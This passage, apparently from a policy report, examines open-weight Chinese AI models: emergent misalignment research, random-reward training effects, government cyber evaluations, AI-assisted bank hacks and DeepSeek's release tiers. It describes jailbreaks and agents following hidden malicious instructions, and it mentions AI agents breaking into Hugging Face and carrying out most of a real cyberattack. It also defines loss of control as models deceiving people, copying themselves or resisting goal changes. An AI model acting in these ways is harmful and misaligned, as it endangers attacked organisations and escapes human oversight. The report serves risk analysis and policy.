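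But few academic teams can do much with the largest models. Drake and Eberstadt stopped at 32 billion parameters because that was the most they could fully retrain on eight high-end Nvidia chips, and Kimi K3 is almost 90 times that size. Safety researchers have therefore gained most from the small Qwen models, which spread the least capability. If Alibaba had published only those, researchers could still have run nearly all of the experiments on emergent misalignment and persona vectors.

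### Do the findings apply to closed models?

The broad findings from open models often hold in closed ones, but the exact rates usually don't. Emergent misalignment occurs in both GPT-4o and Qwen. OpenAI's researchers, who had access to GPT-4o's internals, also found a "misaligned persona" pattern that controlled the effect, much like the directions outside researchers found in Qwen. Drake and Eberstadt point out that bad advice is more potent than insecure code in both models. In GPT-4o, about 75 percent of the coding examples had to be bad to cause misalignment, but only about 25 percent of the health advice.

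The rates are much further apart. GPT-4o's rate was roughly four times Qwen2.5-Coder's, and GPT-4.1's was ten times Qwen2.5-Coder's. Researchers with access only to Qwen might have thought the problem was minor. Rates of honest reasoning vary so widely between model families that a figure for R1 is weak evidence about a closed model.

Many of these studies also rely on Qwen2.5, a 2024 model that is much weaker than the systems companies now deploy. Outsiders can use it to develop a test or discover a possible danger, but a developer that doesn't release its models has to check the result on them itself. When the finding concerns a model's internals, outsiders cannot confirm that the developer checked it properly.

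### Random rewards and hidden training data

Outsiders who do not know what data a model was trained on can mistake something it had already learned for an effect of their own experiment. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) exposed this problem by accident. The team, mostly at the University of Washington, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but replaced the usual reward for correct answers with worse rewards. They then tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems on which it had scored 49.4 percent before training.

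| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with even odds | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Training Qwen models with random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones, even though random rewards carry no information about mathematics. Llama and OLMo models mostly improved little on random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. A researcher who tested a new training method only on Qwen could easily have credited the method with gains that almost any reward would produce.

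Shao and colleagues found a clue in Qwen2.5-Math's reasoning, which often includes Python code even though the model cannot run the code. The model got 60.9 percent of problems right when it wrote code and 28 percent when it did not. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65 to over 90 percent, even with useless rewards.

A later version of *Spurious Rewards* traces this to the cap that GRPO places on changes in a token's probability. If the cap is 20 percent, a token at 2 percent probability reaches it at 2.4 percent, but a token at 90 percent would reach it only at 108 percent, which is impossible. The cap therefore limits increases for rare tokens but never for very common ones. With random rewards, increases and decreases should otherwise roughly cancel out, so this imbalance can strengthen whatever the model already tended to write.

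In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) blame the training data instead. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a test published after Qwen's release, it reproduced none. Qwen had almost certainly seen many of the MATH-500 problems in training. When Wu and colleagues then trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains.

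The memorisation test is convincing, but the arithmetic test is less decisive. Long calculations differ from competition problems, so useless rewards might fail there because the model has no helpful habit to strengthen. Still, the original study offers some support for Wu and colleagues. On a 2025 competition, which the model could not have seen, the weaker rewards changed the model's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

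Part of the gain may also come from an unfairly low starting score. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to the format of a question. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement only brought the model up to the level it already reached without the official chat format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat a simple change of prompt before anyone credits it with better reasoning.

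The review *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) still describes the question as open. It adds a third explanation, that strong models of any family can benefit from random rewards, and cites gains on models other than Qwen. All three explanations could be partly true. Researchers could determine the role of memorised problems much more easily if Alibaba let them search the training data.

The same uncertainty affects safety studies, but less severely. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Both versions share the same undisclosed initial training data, so researchers can be fairly confident that the insecure code caused the change. They can be less certain about why the model was susceptible, such as the suggestion that it had learned a villainous persona from its initial training text.

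Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, before Betley and colleagues published their test questions. Another risk with newer models is that their training data may include those questions and papers about the expected answers. Outsiders cannot rule this out without seeing the data.

Fully open models help with both problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave random rewards to copies of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its training. One copy changed more than another even when both trained on identical answers, so the researchers could study how earlier training affects a model's response to the rewards. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 only as finished models, so nobody outside the company can run the same experiment on the family that started the dispute.

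## How far do the releases spread capabilities?

When a Chinese developer publishes a training method, other developers can use it to improve their own models, but they still need engineers, chips and a model to start from. Publishing weights gives the finished model to anyone with enough hardware to run it. Methods therefore spread capabilities mainly among companies and universities. Weights also reach criminals who could not have trained a model themselves, and nobody can recall weights or methods once they are published.

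### Copying R1's training method

OpenAI launched a reasoning model in September 2024 but kept its training method secret. DeepSeek described a working method when it released R1 four months later, and other teams began testing that method within days. In a project called TinyZero, Jiayi Pan and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, spent less than $30 on computing to train a small Qwen model to solve a number puzzle. The model learned to check and revise its attempts, much as R1-Zero had, but only for that kind of puzzle.

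Another Berkeley project, DeepScaleR, started from a model with 1.5 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. Using GRPO and about $4,500 of computing, the team raised the model's score on a difficult American maths competition from 28.8 to 43.1 percent. Both budgets were small because the teams began with free Chinese weights, and neither included the much larger cost of making the original models.

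Copying the method at a larger scale was harder. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied GRPO to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and scored 30 percent on the same competition, while DeepSeek had reported 47 percent with a similar model. They reached 50 percent only after making several changes, which they published in March 2025 under the name DAPO. DeepSeek's paper had evidently omitted details that even a wealthy laboratory needed time to work out.

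Foreign companies adopted GRPO too. Microsoft used it for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, and Nvidia used it for the largest of its Llama-Nemotron models, which it also trained on R1's outputs. The clearest case is the French company Mistral, which used a modified version for its Magistral model in June 2025. Mistral started from its own weights and did not train on another reasoning model's answers. The model's score on the competition rose from about 27 to 74 percent, and most of that gain came from the kind of reinforcement learning DeepSeek had described.

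Mistral might have managed without DeepSeek's work, because Ai2, the non-profit behind the OLMo models, had published a method in November 2024 for training a model by rewarding answers that a program could check. DeepSeek added strong evidence that such training works on a very large model, which probably saved other developers months of trial and error.

### Products built on Chinese weights

Weights spread further than methods and are harder to track. In April 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives began investigating why American companies use Chinese models. They requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming software. In a joint report with the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that low prices, easy customisation and near-frontier performance were driving adoption.

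It also found that much of this use is hard to track, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that another company sells. The committees compare this with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. That equipment was easier to find than an adapted model, because inspectors could look for physical parts such as the radios on mobile phone masts.

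The committees wanted to promote American alternatives, and three well-known companies are not a representative sample. But the committees' main finding fits the spending data from Ramp and the large number of models derived from Qwen. Most of these products are harmless, but they matter for safety because they show how quickly a developer no longer knows who is using its model and what they have changed.

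### What government testers found

In September 2025 the Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main American government tester, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model, an updated R1, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working with.

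CAISI published these results with a statement from the commerce secretary that "American AI dominates", so it had a political reason to stress the contrast, but the gap is too large to dismiss. It matters most to companies that offer DeepSeek's models to the public, because an attacker who has the weights can remove the refusals altogether, both from DeepSeek's models and from OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open model that CAISI included on the American side.

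Later Chinese models did better on some of these tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) reports that publicly known attacks never hijacked an agent running on the model. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious requests. However, it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop working attacks on software but stated no malicious purpose.

CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive questions about biology. The model answered less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than American ones. CAISI measured only whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. The result is therefore evidence of weaker refusals, but it can't be used to judge whether GLM-5.2 could help someone make a biological weapon.

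The British and American governments tested Kimi K3 together and published their results on 23 July 2026, three days before Moonshot posted the weights. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

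The testers also used ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to write code that exploits each flaw, and it gets more points the more control the code gains. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program. The best American models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

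These results were reassuring about K3 in particular, but they came from a small set of tests. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so K3's one success shows only that it can attack a small, weakly defended system once it has access.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 three weeks later. The company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks of testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then released them under the MIT licence, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. On 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far.

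Japan's AI Safety Institute concluded on 2 October, after testing the older GLM-5.2, that advanced hacking ability had spread to open models only to a limited extent. It then tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 at first scored only 0.61 out of 16, below its predecessor, because it never submitted its code for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed how its software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it and ran the test again.

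| Model | Average score out of 16 | Flaws on which it reached the highest level |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 |

A government that had stopped testing after the first run would have judged GLM-5.3 harmless. Attackers can adjust their own software as the testers did, so a low score is weak evidence that an open model lacks an ability.

The high score also has limits. The institute ran V8 alone, without the other protections in a real browser. The flaws were already public, so the model may have seen published attacks on them during training. GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on only seven flaws, well below the average of 20 for the best American models in the Kimi K3 tests. However, the two sets of testers used different settings.

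Anthropic described the model in stronger terms. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April. Simple attempts to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards worked 64 to 100 percent of the time in their tests, while the same attempts failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic sells a competing product, so independent results deserve more weight. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack simulations at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. GLM-5.3 failed the other ten every time, which is hard to reconcile with the most alarming descriptions.

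### Attacks on South Korean banks

In late September and early October 2026, attackers broke into several South Korean banks and other financial companies. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that the breaches exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. The data included names, incomes and borrowing histories. President Lee Jae Myung said AI had made it possible "to hack with ease even without specialized skills".

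The American security firm CrowdStrike linked the attacks on South Korean banks to an unidentified hacker who probably speaks Chinese, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The attacker used several language models and ARTEX, a Chinese tool that automatically searches networks for weaknesses. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, names two Chinese open models, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3, and one closed American model, xAI's Grok 4.6. The attacker ran sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can also work with other companies' models.

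This is the best-documented misuse of Chinese open models so far, but it does not show that the attack depended on open weights. If the attacker reached the Chinese models through an API, their developers could have detected the activity and closed the account, just as xAI could have. They would have been unable to do this only if the attacker ran a downloaded copy. There is some evidence that criminals run their own copies. The Japanese institute mentions reports of attackers installing open-weight models on hijacked cloud computers.

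Closed models have caused serious incidents too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic noticed the attacks, banned the accounts and warned the victims. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills.

Misuse of open models is probably more common than the known cases suggest, though nobody knows by how much. Anthropic learned of the 2025 attacks by monitoring its own servers, and nobody can monitor a model on a criminal's computer in the same way. Counting known cases therefore will not settle whether open or closed models are more dangerous.

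### How many months behind are open models?

To estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones, researchers find the first closed model that scored as well as a given open model. The lag is the time between the two releases. The estimate depends heavily on which tests they use.

Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months on a broad index from the research group Epoch AI. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, while DeepSeek's own estimate for V4 was three to six months. For hacking, the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.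 The latest estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is six to seven months, based on Epoch's hacking index.

| Open model | Ability tested | Months behind | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 | CAISI, via Digital Watch |
| GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 | AISI |
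| GLM-5.3 | Hacking, several tests combined | 6–7 | Barry |

Public tests tend to make the gap look smaller, because developers may train on the questions or similar ones. In CAISI's July report, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on a public maths test and Mythos Preview 99.5 percent. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Mythos Preview 80.1 percent. The maths test was also too easy to show differences between strong models.

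It is less clear whether the gap in hacking is still closing. The House committees argue that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in hacking, because GLM-5.3 arrived about five months after Mythos Preview and Anthropic found the two comparable at building attacks. Barry's figure implies that across a wider range of tests, GLM-5.3 performed more like the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Both could be right if Z.ai had improved its model's hacking much faster than its other skills. A country worried about attacks on browsers would then have less time to prepare than the average across tests suggests.

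### Marginal risk

Releasing a dangerous model adds little risk if attackers already have something just as good. **Marginal risk** is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to assess it. They ask researchers to state their assumptions and to establish what the threat is, how serious it already was, what defences exist, what the open model adds, and how easily people can defend against the addition. They reviewed earlier studies of misuse and found that most had not measured what open models added.

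By this standard, Kimi K3's release added a little to the risk of cyberattacks. K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. K3 still could not take full control of a target. GLM-5.3 added much more to the risk. It took control of program execution on eight flaws in the Japanese test, while its predecessor had done so on none. Attackers could not easily get the same help elsewhere, because Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview and the public closed models had working safeguards.

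The comparison also depends on how well those safeguards work. If criminals could easily misuse the best closed models, a slightly weaker open model would offer them little except privacy and a lower price. As American companies make their models harder to misuse, the same open model becomes more valuable to attackers, and its marginal risk rises.

A shorter gap raises marginal risk by giving defenders less time. Suppose they need five months to find and repair most of the flaws that a new closed model can exploit. If an equally capable open model arrives after seven months, they have finished two months early. If it arrives after four, attackers can use it for a month against systems that are still vulnerable. In this example, shortening the gap by three months turns a release that adds little danger into one that adds a lot. The five months are only an assumption, and many organisations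 take far longer to update their software.

Price matters too, because a cheap model lets an attacker make many more attempts. The UK institute estimated that one long attack simulation cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These costs are not directly comparable, because V4-Pro was also a weaker attacker.

If each new open model is slightly stronger than the best existing one, officials who judge each release only against the last could approve them all as adding little risk, even though the total increase in risk over two years could be large. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy partly avoids this problem by requiring extra review for any model that matches or beats the best open one. But once one company has released a dangerous model, every other company has a good argument for releasing a similar one.

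### Who benefits more from published knowledge?

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford University, wrote *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) before large language models existed. He distinguished openness about code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, because each kind may have different effects. He expected most openness to be good in the short term, since it lets more people use and improve the technology.

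Bostrom worried mainly about the long-term effects of openness. A developer with a large lead can slow down to make a powerful system safe, but one with competitors close behind may not dare to. Openness shortens the lead and so could make every developer take more risks. It could also reduce the chance that a single company or country controls the technology, which he counted as a benefit. He thought openness about safety methods was more clearly good than openness about capabilities.

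On his argument, a four-month gap matters even if no criminal ever uses an open model. If OpenAI paused for six months to fix a safety problem, and the estimates from 2026 still held, open models would catch up before it finished. But Anthropic and Google would also put pressure on OpenAI, even if every Chinese model were closed.

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe took up the question of misuse in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Publication helps both attackers and defenders, so they asked which side gains more. They suggested several things to consider:

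- whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway
- how well each side can understand and apply it
- how many people will work on a defence
- whether an effective defence exists, and how quickly it can spread

Security researchers often publish software flaws because a company can fix them and send the fix to every customer. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming that the same practice suits AI. A convincing fake message, for example, exploits human trust, which no software update can fix. Biology poses a similar problem because a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

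Criminals need much less skill to use weights than to apply a paper on GRPO, but defenders can use the weights too, at least against hacking. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped that attack can stop many more.

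Henry Papadatos, who directs the non-profit SaferAI, told The Next Web that this is overstated, because criminals adapt faster than their victims. A ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week. Both points fit the theory, because Hugging Face has the engineers to turn a model into a defence quickly and most hospitals do not. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview let selected defenders find more than 10,000 serious flaws before criminals had a similar model, but this head start helps a hospital only if it installs the repairs.

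### Abilities copied from American models

Chinese developers may have obtained some of the capabilities they release from American models. If so, those capabilities left the United States through an API before a Chinese company published them.

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The House committees say the companies used false accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect the models' outputs. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

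Chinese officials had already defended distillation in talks in July, reportedly calling it a standard technique. Reuters reported in November that the two sides also disagree about how much it has helped Chinese models catch up. An unnamed American official said Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

DeepSeek's results show that distillation can work very well. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6 percent on the maths competition when DeepSeek trained it on R1's answers, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek used reinforcement learning instead. A developer that can collect enough answers from a stronger model can therefore save a lot of work.

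But that does not show how much any particular Chinese model draws on American ones. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and that Z.ai did not respond to questions. Similar answers from two models are weak evidence of distillation on their own, because text from American models can also enter training data through ordinary web pages, as DeepSeek said had happened with V3.

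Distillation also cannot explain everything the companies have published. An API returns text, which could not have taught DeepSeek how to build latent attention or run a large model efficiently on Huawei chips. The evidence from hacking results is mixed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was weaker at hacking than at other work. That would make sense if American models refuse most requests for attack code, leaving little to copy. But GLM-5.3 beat Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench, so Z.ai probably did more than copy that model.

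The "main reason" claim therefore goes further than the public evidence, though the agencies may have better evidence that they cannot publish. If they are right, American companies could widen the gap by detecting and blocking the accounts that collect answers, which would give defenders more time. Blocking would give them less time if distillation is only one factor, and in either case it would not affect models that are already public.

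### Policies after a release

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risk after developers lose control of their weights, but only if governments apply them at the right points. The two most obvious are the chips that run a model and the companies that rent out access to it.

Chip controls limit how many copies of a model such as Kimi K3 a country or company can run at once, because the model needs a large group of servers. They also slow the training of the next model, but they are much less useful against a small criminal group, which does not need many copies and can rent computers or steal time on somebody else's. Running the Japanese institute's 41 hacking tasks with GLM-5.3 cost about $680 in total at ordinary API prices.

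Governments could instead require hosting companies to check their customers and watch for attacks. For people who rent access, this would restore some of the service-side safeguards that an open release removes. The rule would be harder to enforce because many companies host the popular models, and some operate where American law does not apply. It would not cover anyone who runs a private copy. It would also burden honest customers, including some who chose open models to avoid being monitored.

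Sanctions on a developer have a similar limit. Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it but does not stop Americans from downloading GLM-5.3. A ban on downloads would be very hard to enforce, and it would hurt safety researchers who rely on Qwen more than criminals, who would ignore it.

The House committees recommend building competitive American open models, tracking where Chinese ones are used, sharing information about threats and punishing illicit distillation. An American alternative could reduce dependence on China but would not reduce misuse, because users could remove its safeguards just as easily. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' hacking abilities does not yet cover open models.

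Other governments have put more effort into preparing for attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to improve their basic security and use AI for defence. After the bank breaches, South Korean regulators considered relaxing rules that keep banks' internal networks separate from the internet, so that banks could use stronger AI tools. The tools could help banks detect attacks, but relaxing the rules would also remove a barrier that attackers now have to cross.

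Japan's institute suggests using test results to decide which flaws to repair first. If an open model can exploit a flaw that earlier models could not, a company would check whether it uses the affected software, whether outsiders can reach that software and whether it has installed the repair. The institute has not yet tested whether this leads to better decisions than existing methods, which rank flaws by severity and by whether criminals already exploit them.

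## Are safety tests and safeguards published as openly as methods?

Chinese developers have generally published far less about what could go wrong with their models than about how they built them. DeepSeek began to change this in late 2026, when it paid for an outside test of its flagship model and then published its rules for releasing weights. It still keeps its most important safety analyses private. Downloaded models don't include the safeguards that run on a developer's service, and most of the protections built into the weights are easy to remove.

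### Safety tests in the R1 paper

DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 described the model's training in detail but included no safety evaluation. The version that Nature published that September added one in its supplementary material. Guo and colleagues tested R1 on public benchmarks and on their own questions, in many languages and under jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). They rated R1 alone as moderately safe, similar to OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and safer with DeepSeek's risk control system switched on.

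That system runs on DeepSeek's servers. It searches conversations for risky words and sends suspicious conversations to another model for review. Guo and colleagues described the design, so a company that hosts R1 can build its own version.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) also use R1 as a warning in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Z.ai and Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI's guide to releasing open weights. They point out that better reasoning makes a jailbroken model more useful to someone planning harm, and that further training can weaken a model's protections.

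The safety tests published in Nature measured how often R1 gave unsafe answers, not how much a skilled attacker could achieve with it. They came out eight months after DeepSeek posted the weights, too late to affect the release.

### Model cards, commitments and ratings

The shortcomings DeepSeek listed in *DeepSeek-V4* mostly concern design and performance, such as a "relatively complex" architecture. American companies tend to reveal little about how they train their best models but publish long safety reports on them.

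Outside researchers have only partly filled the gap. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company commissioned from the firm Superagent, says that dedicated independent safety studies of open models "barely exist". In the study, Claude Opus 4.8 did better than all three open models, both on standard tests and against attacks that adapted to the model. Nemotron comes from the American company Nvidia, so the weakness isn't limited to Chinese models.

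Broader ratings are similar. In December 2025, no company scored above a C+ on the Future of Life Institute's safety index. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba were in the D range, but so were Meta and xAI.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described growing concern about risk alongside China's technical breakthroughs. Chinese companies have also made safety commitments that closely resemble those companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, including promises to test for severe threats and be open about models' limits. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), newer commitments also ask companies to assess how people could abuse AI "in frontier fields". These promises are general, and a company can keep them without publishing any test results.

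By late 2026, some developers had begun to let outside firms test their models before release. Z.ai let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before it opened the API and then posted the weights. Tencent had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*).

OpenAI set a higher standard for open models when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the model for biological and cyber misuse, compared it with other open and closed models, and published the results. This kind of test shows what an attacker could get out of the weights, which matters more for an open release than how reliably the original model refuses harmful requests.

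### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026

DeepSeek's 12-page document is a public summary of an internal policy. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, change or shut down a model. Examples include a model that copies itself, deceives people or resists changes to its goals.

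In each of the four areas, DeepSeek assesses what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that tendency is a separate question because a model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so poses a different problem from one that does.

DeepSeek answers these questions and grants approval separately for its online service and the weights. Before releasing any weights, it must test the model in all four areas without the online service's safeguards.

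It then compares the model with the strongest models that anyone can download and the leading models that companies offer only through controlled access. It uses this comparison to assign the model a tier in each area.

| Tier | Ability in that area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The model passes the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open model, but below the closed frontier | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, testing without service-side safeguards, and approval by the ethics committee; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
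| L3 | Equal to or above the closed frontier | No release unless the red-line analysis finds a documented safety margin; the committee must also approve |

A red line is an outcome that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after safeguards. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

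### A model with one dangerous ability

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model that is weaker than the best open model in chemistry and biology, in manipulation, and in loss of control, so it is rated L1 in those three areas. In cyberattacks it matches the best closed model, so it is rated L3 there. The three low ratings don't offset the high one, because DeepSeek doesn't average the ratings or use the model's overall benchmark ranking.

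DeepSeek could still offer the model online if the model passed the separate assessment for online use. The company could then block suspicious requests and close the accounts of people who kept making them. It could not post the weights unless a red-line analysis showed a large enough safety margin for cyberattacks and that result was recorded.

Without that margin, DeepSeek could try to reduce the model's hacking skill and test it again. If the new version was worse at hacking than the best closed models but still better than every open model, it would be L2, and the committee could approve its release. The company could also keep the original on its own servers and publish only the weaker version.

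Uneven models like this exist. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, an article on the news site it-daily, reported that DeepSeek's August 2026 update had mixed results on general benchmarks but was impressive at finding security flaws. The updated model was probably still some way from L3. In CAISI's tests, the April version had scored 32 percent on one set of hacking challenges, compared with 71 percent for GPT-5.5.

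### How the comparison moves

The tiers compare a model with others available at the time, so the same ability can move to a lower tier without becoming less dangerous. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a hacking test and the best closed one scores 70. A new DeepSeek model that scores 55 is L2 and needs a red-line analysis. DeepSeek approves and releases it, and Z.ai then releases a model that scores 62. If DeepSeek's next model scores 61, it is L1, even though it is better at hacking than the DeepSeek model that needed a red-line analysis.

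The boundary for L3 moves as well. If the closed frontier rises to 80, a model that scores 72 drops from L3 to L2. American companies therefore have some influence over what DeepSeek can release. If they held back their strongest models, the boundary would stop rising and DeepSeek would reach L3 sooner. It is unclear from the policy's public descriptions how it treats a restricted model such as Claude Mythos Preview.

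Comparing models this way reflects the idea of marginal risk and has the same weakness, because many small increases can add up. DeepSeek has partly allowed for this. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an account of the policy, lists five things the company records about each possible harm: its severity, its likelihood, the uncertainty of the estimate, what the release adds, and how much the release contributes cumulatively. In the example, staff filling in the last entry should notice that open models have gone from 50 to 62, partly because of DeepSeek's own releases.

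However, recording the total does not limit it. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, so no total would automatically stop a release. Models rated L1 also do not require the red-line analysis, where a large total would matter most. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers regularly check whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold. DeepSeek could do that by running a red-line analysis at set intervals, whatever its latest model's tier.

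### Who checks, and what stays private

An ethics committee of at least seven people oversees DeepSeek's risk management policy. Its members come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The committee can invite outside experts but does not need their approval. DeepSeek also keeps the teams that test models separate from those that manage releases. This helps, although both groups still work for a company whose reputation depends on open models.

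Each new model will come with a model card that confirms DeepSeek has evaluated it, summarises the results, including any outside tests, and explains the decision to release. That is considerably more than the company published about danger when it released R1. But DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analyses of safety margins. Outsiders would learn that it found an L3 model safe enough, but they couldn't check the reasoning or do anything about the released weights if DeepSeek was wrong.

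The policy also calls for licences and acceptable-use terms that cover the four kinds of harm. DeepSeek mostly uses the permissive MIT licence, so it will have to add separate terms or change its licence. Such terms would not stop a criminal, but they would give DeepSeek grounds to object when a business misuses a model.

刘 doubts that companies will always keep to voluntary safety rules when the rules conflict with their commercial interests. Some American companies have recently held back despite the cost to their business. 刘 reports that OpenAI paused training of an internal model to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the first stage of its next model's training from November 2026 to January 2027. DeepSeek's policy was two days old in early December, so the company had not yet had to choose between following it and releasing a flagship model.

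### The framework behind the red lines

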